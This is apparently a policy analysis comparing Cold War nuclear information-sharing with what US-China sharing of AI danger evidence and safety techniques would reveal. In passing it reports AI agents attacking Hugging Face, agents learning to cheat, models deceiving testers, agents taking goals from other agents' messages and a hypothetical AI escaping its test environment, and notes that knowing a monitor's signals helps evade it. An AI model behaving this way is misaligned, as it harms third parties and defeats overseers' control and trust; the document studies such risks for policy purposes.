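A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some with allied forces, and a thief or an officer acting without orders might have set one off. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to fit these locks to every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962), required extra money for the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons.

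An unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that destroyed the United States, so Washington wanted Soviet weapons to have coded locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American lock programme in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Moscow could learn from it that the Americans took the problem seriously and believed the locks could solve it. The speech revealed only that this safety technique existed, and because the government kept the designs secret, Soviet engineers still had to invent their own version.

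The Soviet Union tightened its control over nuclear weapons and eventually fitted locks to them. It is hard to tell how much the speech contributed, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had taken place only two months earlier. During the crisis, Fidel Castro had urged Moscow to launch a nuclear strike if American forces invaded Cuba. Soviet leaders had already worried about unauthorised use, and the crisis made them more determined to keep every nuclear decision in Moscow. They therefore had a motive to tighten control before the speech, though it may have suggested a way to do so.

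American officials debated whether to give Pakistan PALs, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They did not share them either time. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, quotes a New York Times investigation of the reasons. State Department officials ruled that the transfer would break American law and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Some in the administration feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, a concern that had also stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. Many of the government's nuclear experts still wanted to share the locks because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists.

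Pakistan objected too, because it suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable Pakistani weapons. A recipient therefore has to trust a technique as well as a warning. A hidden flaw in a device can do more damage than a false statement, because the recipient builds the device into its own weapons.

The United States instead supplied helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, and paid for a security training centre, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Such equipment protects a weapon from the outside, so neither side has to reveal how its warheads work. Pakistani officials later said their weapons had Pakistani-designed code locks.

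Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares cases like these in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) and stresses the technology's complexity. An engineer can understand the idea of a simple lock from a speech, while more advanced locks sit deep inside the warhead and take practical knowledge to fit. Scientists pass on that knowledge by working together, which requires trust between the two sides. This helps explain why the United States could be fairly open with an enemy in 1962 but refused a partner 40 years later.

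The largest transfer of nuclear safeguards came after the Cold War. From the early 1990s, the United States paid for secure containers, safer railway wagons and better protection at Russian nuclear sites. Russia ended most of this cooperation in late 2014, as relations broke down over Ukraine. US cooperation with China has been similarly fragile. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit organisation, a meeting there in July continued only the discussions between experts.

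### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a study of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. If enough soot rose into the stratosphere, it would spread around the world and block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton nuclear war, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) traces how scientists and governments responded.

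This evidence of danger had direct consequences for strategy. If the study was right, a country that destroyed all its enemy's weapons in a surprise attack could still starve in the cold that followed. Sagan put the threshold for this catastrophe at 500 to 2,000 warheads, far fewer than either superpower had. A government that believed this had less reason to plan a first strike and less use for a large arsenal.

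Soviet scientists got the basic data early, probably at a review meeting in Boston in April 1983, and by August they had presented their own study at a conference in Italy. Vladimir Aleksandrov, who led the work, had visited the United States three times since 1978 under a scientific exchange agreement and had brought home two versions of an American climate model. He had also used an American research centre's Cray-1 supercomputer, which could do in about eight minutes a calculation that took 40 hours on his computer in Moscow.

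Newspapers reported the Soviet study as independent confirmation. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment later released, disputed this on the grounds that nearly all the study's ideas, data and models were American. The Soviet team did contribute the first test of the idea with a three-dimensional model, and it later let the smoke move. But it assumed about 700 million tons of smoke, while the American study had assumed 100 to 300 million, and it treated the smoke and dust as if they absorbed all the sunlight. It found that temperatures over the United States would fall by about 40°C, compared with about 10°C in other two- and three-dimensional studies.

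The CIA also noted that Soviet scientists admitted errors in private while the official line remained that nuclear winter was certain and severe. Higher authorities in Moscow apparently vetoed joint experiments, and Soviet scientists could not supply data from their country's own atmospheric nuclear tests when Americans asked for it. The agency concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to turn Western opinion against American weapons. (It acknowledged that a few Western scientists thought more highly of the Soviet work.)

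### Did nuclear winter change policy?

Soviet leaders heard the warning. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist behind the Soviet research, said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff. The CIA still expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy, because the science wasn't yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own weapons programmes in response. The United States had weakened the warning by its own conduct, which Soviet analysts could have seen from the American budget alone.

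The agency also thought that Soviet officials would demand exceptionally high standards of proof, because the finding contradicted their plans for massive early strikes. A convincing warning about one dangerous technology can also shift an arms race to another. If Soviet officials did accept the finding, they might build smaller and more accurate warheads, or put more effort into conventional forces, biological weapons and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, instead of simply cutting their forces.

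Washington reacted in much the same way. The Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that the nuclear winter findings only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which it was already trying to do through deterrence. President Reagan used the findings to justify his planned missile defence system, while Moscow used them to argue that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 1986 that the administration was cautious about changing defence policy in response to the theory. Scouras and colleagues doubt that either government changed its nuclear policy or strategy as a result, and find no definitive evidence that the theory contributed significantly to the arms cuts of the late 1980s.

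But the American physicist Frank von Hippel, who took part in the scientists' exchanges, told the documentary producer Retro Report that Mikhail Gorbachev had said nuclear winter increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, three months after the CIA finished its assessment. Velikhov was one of his advisers, as von Hippel recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). The CIA was probably right that Moscow used the research as propaganda, but the same scientists also gave a future leader a reason to worry. Von Hippel's account doesn't show that this concern drove Gorbachev's decisions, however, and Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons to want the arms race to end.

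Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. Better models in the 1980s mostly found a smaller effect than the original study, though still a serious one. Two American government laboratories have since studied a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan. One found no nuclear winter, while the other found a larger effect on the climate. They disagree largely about how the cities would burn, which nobody can test directly.

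### Persuading a rival that a weapon wouldn't work

Scientists had more visible success when they argued that a weapon would be futile. In the late 1960s, American physicists persuaded senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences were fairly easy to defeat and would provoke the other side to build more missiles. Von Hippel credits those discussions with helping lay the foundation for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

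The argument resumed in 1983, when Reagan announced his plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. A group of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds. They hadn't, and the physicist Richard Garwin explained the weaknesses of the American proposals, such as the difficulty of telling warheads from lightweight decoys in space. The Soviet group then advised its government to rely on cheap countermeasures instead of copying the American programme. By 1985 Gorbachev was calling missile defence "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years his government phased out most of the similar programmes he had inherited.

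This evidence did more to lower the value of winning than to raise the fear of disaster. In the report's earlier model, a rival that gives the danger a probability of 0.1 races because winning is worth 100. If evidence reduced that value to 40, racing would add 8 to its expected winnings and 9 to its expected losses, so the rival would take care even without a stronger warning. The comparison has limits, since Velikhov had already led a critical review of Soviet laser schemes and may not have needed much persuading. The account also comes from a participant who sympathised with the aim.

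Openness also corrected an American belief about Soviet lasers. In 1985 the Pentagon had published an ominous picture of a Soviet laser site in Kazakhstan as evidence of an advanced missile defence programme. Velikhov got permission for Americans to inspect the site in 1989. An American weapons expert who saw pictures of the lasers called them "toys". The most powerful one the inspectors found produced 20 kilowatts, while the United States was testing one of about a megawatt, 50 times as powerful.

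### Promises to report accidents

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to share evidence of nuclear danger. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, where two special groups worked on accidental war while the main negotiators discussed weapons. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) requires each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It must do the same if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects or someone interferes with that system. Each country must also announce test launches that will cross its borders in the other's direction.

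The agreement largely treats warnings separately from safeguards. Each country promises to maintain and improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", but neither has to explain how they work. A country gives up little by sending a notification, because it concerns an event that the other side might otherwise mistake for an attack. Both sides have a reason to send notifications and to believe them, since neither gains from a war that starts by mistake. Urgent messages would go over the hot line, the direct link between Washington and Moscow. The two countries later set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine messages.

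Each government still decides for itself whether an event is serious enough to report. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training exercise into an American warning computer, which showed a massive Soviet attack. The news leaked, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missile launches, and the public didn't learn of it until the 1990s. In both cases officers recognised the error quickly, so a government could argue that it had no duty to notify the other side. But reports of these near misses would have shown the other side how unreliable warning systems could be.

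The nuclear accident at Chernobyl led to a wider promise to share warnings. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but Moscow announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, a country must report an accident if radioactive material might cross a border and affect another country's safety. The report must include the time and place, the known or likely cause, and the data that others need to protect themselves, but it doesn't have to include the reactor's design. Reports on accidents with nuclear weapons are voluntary.

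A country warned of radioactive fallout can act without the sender's technology, for example by keeping cattle indoors, banning contaminated milk or distributing iodine tablets. Learning how to prevent another accident requires a fuller and more accurate account of what went wrong. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna an unusually detailed report on the Chernobyl accident, but mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 an international advisory group revised its earlier conclusions and gave much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the reaction as they entered the core.

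The convention has not ended secrecy. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The levels posed little risk to health in the rest of Europe, so Russia could argue that it had nothing to report.

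### Operation Shocker

Information about a weapon can also make a rival want it. For 23 years, in an operation called Shocker, American intelligence used the army sergeant Joseph Cassidy as a double agent to pass secrets to Soviet military intelligence. Some of the documents suggested that American chemists had made a nerve agent stable enough to use as a weapon, when in fact they had tried and failed. The operation's planners hoped that the Soviet Union would waste money on a dead end, but they took the risk that Soviet chemists would solve the problem.

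The journalist David Wise told the story in *Cassidy's Run* (2000). In its description of the book, the publisher, Penguin Random House, suggests only that the ploy "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. The mechanism is plausible, because a laboratory director who believes the enemy has made a weapon work can ask for money to match it, and chemists who believe a solution exists will search for longer.

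There is little evidence that the false documents had an effect. No released Soviet record shows that they started or changed a project. The Soviet Union had captured German nerve gas technology and a production plant at the end of the Second World War and had a large chemical weapons programme of its own, so it had reason to seek stronger agents whatever Cassidy delivered. Soviet chemists did develop the highly toxic Novichok agents from the 1970s, but the timing alone can't show that Shocker caused this.

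Shocker was also more likely than a warning to prompt imitation. The documents contained formulas that gave chemists something to work on, and they reached Moscow as stolen secrets, which a government tends to trust more than an official warning from its enemy. However, a dangerous-capability result that anyone can check, such as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, is believable even when it is shared openly.

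### Which kind of sharing has the better record?

The cases can be compared by what the disclosure cost the sender and what the recipient did:

| What one side disclosed | Kind | Main cost to the sender | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of coded locks, 1962 | Evidence about a technique | Very small | Fitted its own locks later, after Cuba had supplied a motive |
| Security equipment for Pakistan | Technique, without the locks | Money | Accepted equipment; reported its own locks |
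| Security equipment for Russia, 1990s | Technique | Money | Used it until relations broke down |
| Nuclear winter research | Evidence | Access to American models and computers | Briefed its leaders and made propaganda; no clear change in policy |
| Flaws in missile defence | Evidence about a weapon's value | Small | Signed a treaty in 1972; ended most similar programmes after 1985 |
| Accidents, under the 1971 and 1986 agreements | Evidence | Embarrassment | Could avoid a mistaken response or protect its population |
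| False nerve gas secrets | Capability information | Risk of a stronger enemy weapon | Unknown |

Sharing evidence has the better record, mainly because rivals could do it while they were still rivals. The superpowers signed the 1971 agreement during the Vietnam War, and their scientists discussed nuclear winter in one of the most hostile years of the Cold War. Washington gave Moscow no comparable hardware until the Soviet Union was collapsing. Hardly any cases therefore show what happens when a country gives a complete safety technique to an active rival. The good results in Russia in the 1990s may owe more to friendlier politics than to the equipment.

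Sharing evidence had modest effects. It worked best when the recipient could easily act on it, as with an accident report, or when it gave people inside the rival's government an argument for something they already favoured, as with missile defence. It had the least effect when the rival would have had to give up a central part of its strategy. Shocker is a reason to keep weapon designs out of warnings, but it is weak evidence that warnings in general cause arms races.

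McNaughton's speech suggests a middle course between sharing a technique and withholding it. A leader can tell its rival that a remedy exists and roughly what it does. This keeps the rival from searching in the wrong place and does the leader little harm. Because the rival builds the device itself, it has little reason to suspect a kill switch. This works only if the rival's engineers are good enough to build it.

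### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so Kennedy could order locks for every weapon in NATO commands and let an official describe them in public. In AI, companies hold most of the evidence and nearly all the techniques. The 1971 agreement depends on a government knowing when one of its weapons is involved in an accident, but Washington might learn that an AI system had escaped an American company's test environment only when the company chose to report it. A similar agreement on AI would need domestic rules requiring companies to tell their government quickly.

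Locks also didn't make bombs more powerful, though they could encourage speed by making a government more willing to deploy a weapon. Many AI safety techniques change the model itself, and training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon. The nuclear cases therefore make sharing techniques look safer than it would be in AI. They are a better guide to measures outside the model, such as network isolation or a rule for stopping a test when an alarm sounds.

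Nobody disputed that a nuclear explosion was dangerous, so the negotiators of 1971 could start with who should notify whom. An AI incident report is the closest parallel, because the harm has already happened. Misalignment findings are more like the research on nuclear winter. They predict a disaster that hasn't occurred, they depend on artificial conditions, and some of the people who publicise them want governments to change policy. If the comparison holds, both governments could fund misalignment research, brief their leaders on it and cite it against each other for years without slowing AI development.

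Chinese researchers can provide independent confirmation of AI dangers, which Aleksandrov's study did not do for nuclear winter, because they can test Chinese AI models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory has done. Soviet scientists had to borrow American climate models and could never test the theory on a real war.

AI accidents are easier to hide than nuclear ones. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl more than 1,000 kilometres away, which forced Moscow to acknowledge the accident. If an AI escapes its test environment but is caught inside the company's own network, a foreign government has nothing to measure. A promise to report AI incidents would therefore depend more on honesty than the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents does.

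Rivals also have less time with AI than they had in the Cold War. Coded locks stayed useful for decades after 1962, so sharing the idea a few years late would still have kept most of its value. The Pentagon's report to Congress on nuclear winter came more than a year after the original study. China's best released AI models are only months behind America's, so a warning that took that long would reach laboratories after they had built the dangerous system.

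## What does each kind of sharing reveal to the rival's intelligence services?

Moscow would have learned from an accident notice under the 1971 nuclear agreement that something had gone wrong, but not how an American warhead worked. A danger in an AI system is harder to describe without describing the system. An analyst in Beijing who receives a warning will ask what the Americans must have built or measured to learn of the danger. The answer depends a good deal on whether the warning concerns a test score, an accident or a model's motives. Sharing a safety technique reveals different information from any of these warnings.

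### What an analyst can work out

A dangerous-capability result shows how strong the sender's models are. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It said it would soon release the model broadly but would at first give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI publishes what its thresholds mean, so foreign analysts could roughly infer the model's abilities before they could try it.

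A score reveals more. Suppose the best public models gain five points a month on some test and now reach 65, and the leader reports that an unreleased model scored 80. An analyst can conclude that the leader's laboratories are about three months ahead of the products they sell. That estimate may also affect how hard the rival races. The score loses its intelligence value once the model goes on sale.

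An incident report reveals less about a developer's strengths and more about its weaknesses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert eight days after its agents began attacking Hugging Face, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the company's admission that it could have reacted sooner. A spy agency that wanted to steal an American model might take those eight days as a hint of how long an intruder could go unnoticed, though a loose one, since the monitoring watched AI agents and not human intruders. OpenAI lost little by publishing such details in late August, when it was already making repairs, but revealing them in mid-July would have been more dangerous.

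To explain a misalignment finding, a developer usually has to describe the training behind it. When OpenAI reported that its agents had learned to cheat, it also revealed to competitors something about the tasks it used and how it scored them. A finding can also show a rival how to attack the model. A rival that learns that American agents adopt goals from other agents' messages can try sending them such messages. This information stays useful for as long as companies or armed forces run models with the same weakness. Saying only that a model deceived its testers reveals much less.

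Sharing a safety technique is meant to pass on working knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern as RAND, that some of this knowledge also makes models more capable. A technique also reveals what the recipient would have to defeat, since someone who knows which signs a monitor looks for can design an attack that avoids them. Sharing measures that work outside the model reveals less.

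### Evidence from the government's own tests and spies

Evidence that a government gathered itself may reveal its methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). If the United States shared a result from one of these tests, China would learn what the agency tests for and perhaps how it runs the tests.

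The problem is worse when the evidence comes from spying. Suppose American intelligence intercepted a message about an AI escaping from a Chinese laboratory's test environment, and the laboratory had not told its own government. A warning to Beijing might prevent a disaster, but it would also start a search for the leak. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson study this dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). Governments often know that another country is breaking international rules but keep quiet to protect their sources and methods, meaning the people and techniques that supplied the information.

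Carnegie and Carson find that governments disclose more when an international organisation can receive the material and keep it confidential. In the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency began to play this role for intelligence about secret nuclear programmes. The arrangement works because the suspected country doesn't see the evidence, so it helps much less with an AI warning meant for the rival itself.

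The table compares the main items. The periods in it are rough estimates because they depend on how quickly the rival catches up and how quickly the sender makes repairs.

| What the leader shares | What the recipient can infer | How long it stays sensitive | Can editing remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability result | Strength of unreleased models; size of the lead | Months, until release or until the rival catches up | Partly, but a vaguer result is less convincing |
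| Incident report | Network layout, speed of detection, gaps in monitoring | Weeks for a flaw the company can repair; longer for staff habits | Mostly |
| Misalignment finding | Training tasks and rewards; ways to manipulate the model | As long as models with the same weakness stay in use | Partly, by giving the behaviour without the cause |
| Result of a secret government test | What the agency can test and how | Years | Partly |
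| Warning based on spying | Who or what supplied the information | As long as the source is useful or in danger | Sometimes |
| Technique that changes the model | How to build it, how to evade it, perhaps how to improve performance | Until the rival develops its own version | Hardly, since the useful part is the sensitive part |
| Safeguard outside the model | How the sender organises its tests | Briefly | Mostly |

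### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in joint research between rival countries. Safety work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. It could help the rival catch up with the leader. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, as when a study of AI-driven cyberattacks requires detailed knowledge of a country's power grid. A partner could also use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software both sides will rely on.

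Bucknall and colleagues then consider these risks in four areas of research. They judge verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out work on the last two.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. It carries relatively little risk because it usually confirms something the other side has already stated. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. But inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also notice its security systems, and a partner could build a flaw into the checking tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

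Protocols record what both sides already know, so they need not reveal anything new. They include standards for reporting AI incidents, which define what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and who must tell whom. The United States and China will need such rules for their incident channel, and could negotiate them without describing any real incidents.

Infrastructure means shared computers and research software. The computers could also run dangerous projects, but a general testing tool reveals little about any country's models.

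Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how safe it is. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers need methods that draw out its full abilities, and those methods can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", an instruction that testers found useful and some developers have since built into their products. A score for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target. In joint tests, the partner may get access to the model itself.

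This ranking doesn't match the division between evidence and technique. Standards for incident reports and tests for dangerous capabilities both concern evidence, but the standards rank as safer and the tests as riskier. Monitors are a safety technique, and Bucknall and colleagues also think rivals could study how well monitoring and control systems work without the risks of testing models directly. Their ranking applies to joint projects, however, and a government that only sends a message gives its rival no chance to plant a back door.

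### Detail that convinces and detail that exposes

Rivals could save money by agreeing not to build weapons, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because the inspections needed to catch cheating also show an enemy where a country is vulnerable. One side needs a minimum of openness to be reassured, and the other can safely allow only a limited amount. If the minimum is above that limit, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War.

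An AI warning has similar limits. The rival needs enough detail to stop suspecting a bluff, but the leader can safely share only so much. An incident like the Hugging Face breach can probably meet both conditions, because the victim can confirm the attack and the developer can describe it without publishing its training methods. For other dangers, any convincing evidence may reveal too much. If a government says that AI has made its laboratories' research much faster, the proof consists largely of measurements that would help the rival speed up too.

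The leader may also lose the advantage of a secret by revealing it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long ask when governments reveal a hidden military capability to an opponent. Revealing it can deter the opponent, but also gives the opponent a chance to prepare a defence. They argue that a government is more likely to reveal a capability if it has other ways to achieve the same effect, and if the opponent would struggle to counter it.

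By that standard, the United States should be reluctant to reveal hacking ability. Flaws in common software are easy to fix once people know about them, and an intelligence agency may have no other way into a particular foreign network. If a warning leads China to repair its systems, American spies could lose their access, even if China learns nothing about American AI. The agency best placed to confirm such a danger may therefore be the one most opposed to sharing it. If the government sends the warning anyway, Beijing has some reason to believe it, because the United States put its own access at risk by sending it.

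### What Anthropic redacted

In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). They thought AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

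Evidence that AI models can help build their successors is a warning of danger, because such models could improve faster than anyone can check them. It also reveals a capability that every laboratory wants. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

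Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

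The data METR saw help explain Anthropic's caution. They included results from different stages of training, the computing power spent on training in each subject, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The scores and forecasts would show a rival how far ahead Anthropic was and expected to be. The division of computing power would show which investments Anthropic thought worthwhile, sparing the rival some failed experiments. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A rival could use that analysis to see which problems to solve.

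The public version still reveals a good deal, including scores for some unreleased models and, as Brinsa points out, the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy enough chips might find this encouraging, since it suggests that research can speed up without ever-larger training runs. But running AI models as researchers also takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic seems to have guarded how it became faster more closely than how strong its models were.

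Redaction made the warning less convincing. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A Chinese official who had only the public report would not have known how close to two the company thought it was.

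On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give a House of Commons committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something did not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic won't trust an ally's legislators with the evidence, it is very unlikely to let the US government give it to China.

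Misalignment has been easier to discuss openly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined another part of the same August report. Anthropic could have redacted any of the review or stopped its publication, but it redacted nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and so had fewer secrets to reveal.

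### A warning about broken codes

The second case began in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

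VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters' sources, who were more definite. They said Anthropic had been holding off since October, Google's research had almost stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, and whether to claim the right to see any significant finding first.

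On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies told the public that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", as reported in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). A foreign analyst would notice the difference in tone and might guess that the NSA was more worried than the other two bodies.

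Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Those dates could help an outsider work out which generation of models made the discoveries and how long the work took.

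Even this cautious statement gives a specialist several clues. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the specialist can rule out programming errors. They do not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Those standards replace older methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, so the older methods are the obvious place to search. Since two laboratories succeeded separately, a third with similar models could probably do the same. The companies had planned to adopt the new standards several years from now but will now do so in the first half of 2027, which suggests how much time they think they have.

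The most valuable clue may be that the weaknesses exist at all. Mathematicians can spend years on a problem without knowing whether it has a solution, and Chinese mathematicians now know that this one does. It is uncertain how soon they could use that knowledge. Chinese models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, and if the same lag applied to this kind of mathematics, Chinese laboratories could make similar discoveries in the first half of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching. Organisations that switch later would be exposed. The right attack will still be useful after the switch, because anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can use it to read them.

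The US government could hardly have warned Americans without also warning China, because thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies need to replace their encryption, and a message to all of them is effectively public. Sending China the same message separately would therefore have revealed nothing more.

Anthropic behaved differently when nobody was using the vulnerable code. In July it described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them warned defenders without giving attackers anything to target.

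### Is evidence cheaper to share than technique?

The cryptography case reverses the usual argument for sharing evidence and withholding remedies. Any Chinese bank can read and adopt the post-quantum standards, which are the remedy, but the companies have withheld the evidence because a full account of a mathematical weakness is most of what an attacker needs. In METR's case, too, the evidence would have served as a guide to faster research.

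Both cases fit the engineer test better than the labels. The conclusion that AI has doubled the pace of research only gives readers a reason to worry, while the measurements behind it would help them speed up their own work. Similarly, the news that some codes are weaker than people thought would help readers less than the mathematics that proves it. Safety techniques, from network isolation to training methods, vary just as much in how much they would help a rival.

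A bare warning usually reveals less to the rival's intelligence services than a technique that changes the model, but the evidence that would make the warning convincing may reveal more than either. This is a serious problem for a leader that hopes to slow its rival with evidence alone, because a warning without that evidence looks most like a bluff.

The two cases probably exaggerate the problem, however, because both concern abilities that a competitor would want. Incident reports and misalignment findings mostly concern failures, which companies have been more willing to publish. Anthropic's redactions also protected it from OpenAI and Google as much as from China. A company bears the whole loss if a commercial secret gets out but receives only a small share of the benefit if a warning prevents a disaster, so it will redact more than its country would want. Byrne similarly complained that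 companies put competition ahead of public safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. A government would have to decide how much the second reason matters without the first.

The leader also has to weigh what sharing reveals against how much good it is likely to do. With the numbers from the earlier model, a true warning that persuades the rival to take care is worth 110 to the leader. If the warning has only one chance in ten of working, its expected value is 11, and a leak that raised the rival's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points would outweigh it. A technique that halves the danger from a rival that is certain to race is worth 60, so the leader could accept a much bigger leak with it. Evidence can therefore reveal less than a technique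 and still be the worse thing to share if the rival is unlikely to listen.

### What the sender learns

The sender also learns about its rival. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July that Washington should keep talking to China about AI for its own security. She told an audience in San Francisco that talks show where China is going, how it is getting there and where it has succeeded or failed, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A country that stays away from talks also loses a chance to understand the other side's vulnerabilities, and perhaps to exploit them.

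The recipient of a warning can reveal such information even if it says little. If the United States described an escape from a test environment and Chinese specialists asked how to isolate a network, their laboratories might well lack good isolation. If they asked only about the model's abilities, the United States would learn something about China's priorities. A Chinese account of a similar accident would be even more valuable, particularly if it involved a military system, which American researchers can't download and test as they can Kimi or GLM.

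The United States probably has less technical information to gain, since Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their best models. It knows less about the companies' unreleased models and about who in the Chinese government decides when a model is too dangerous to use.

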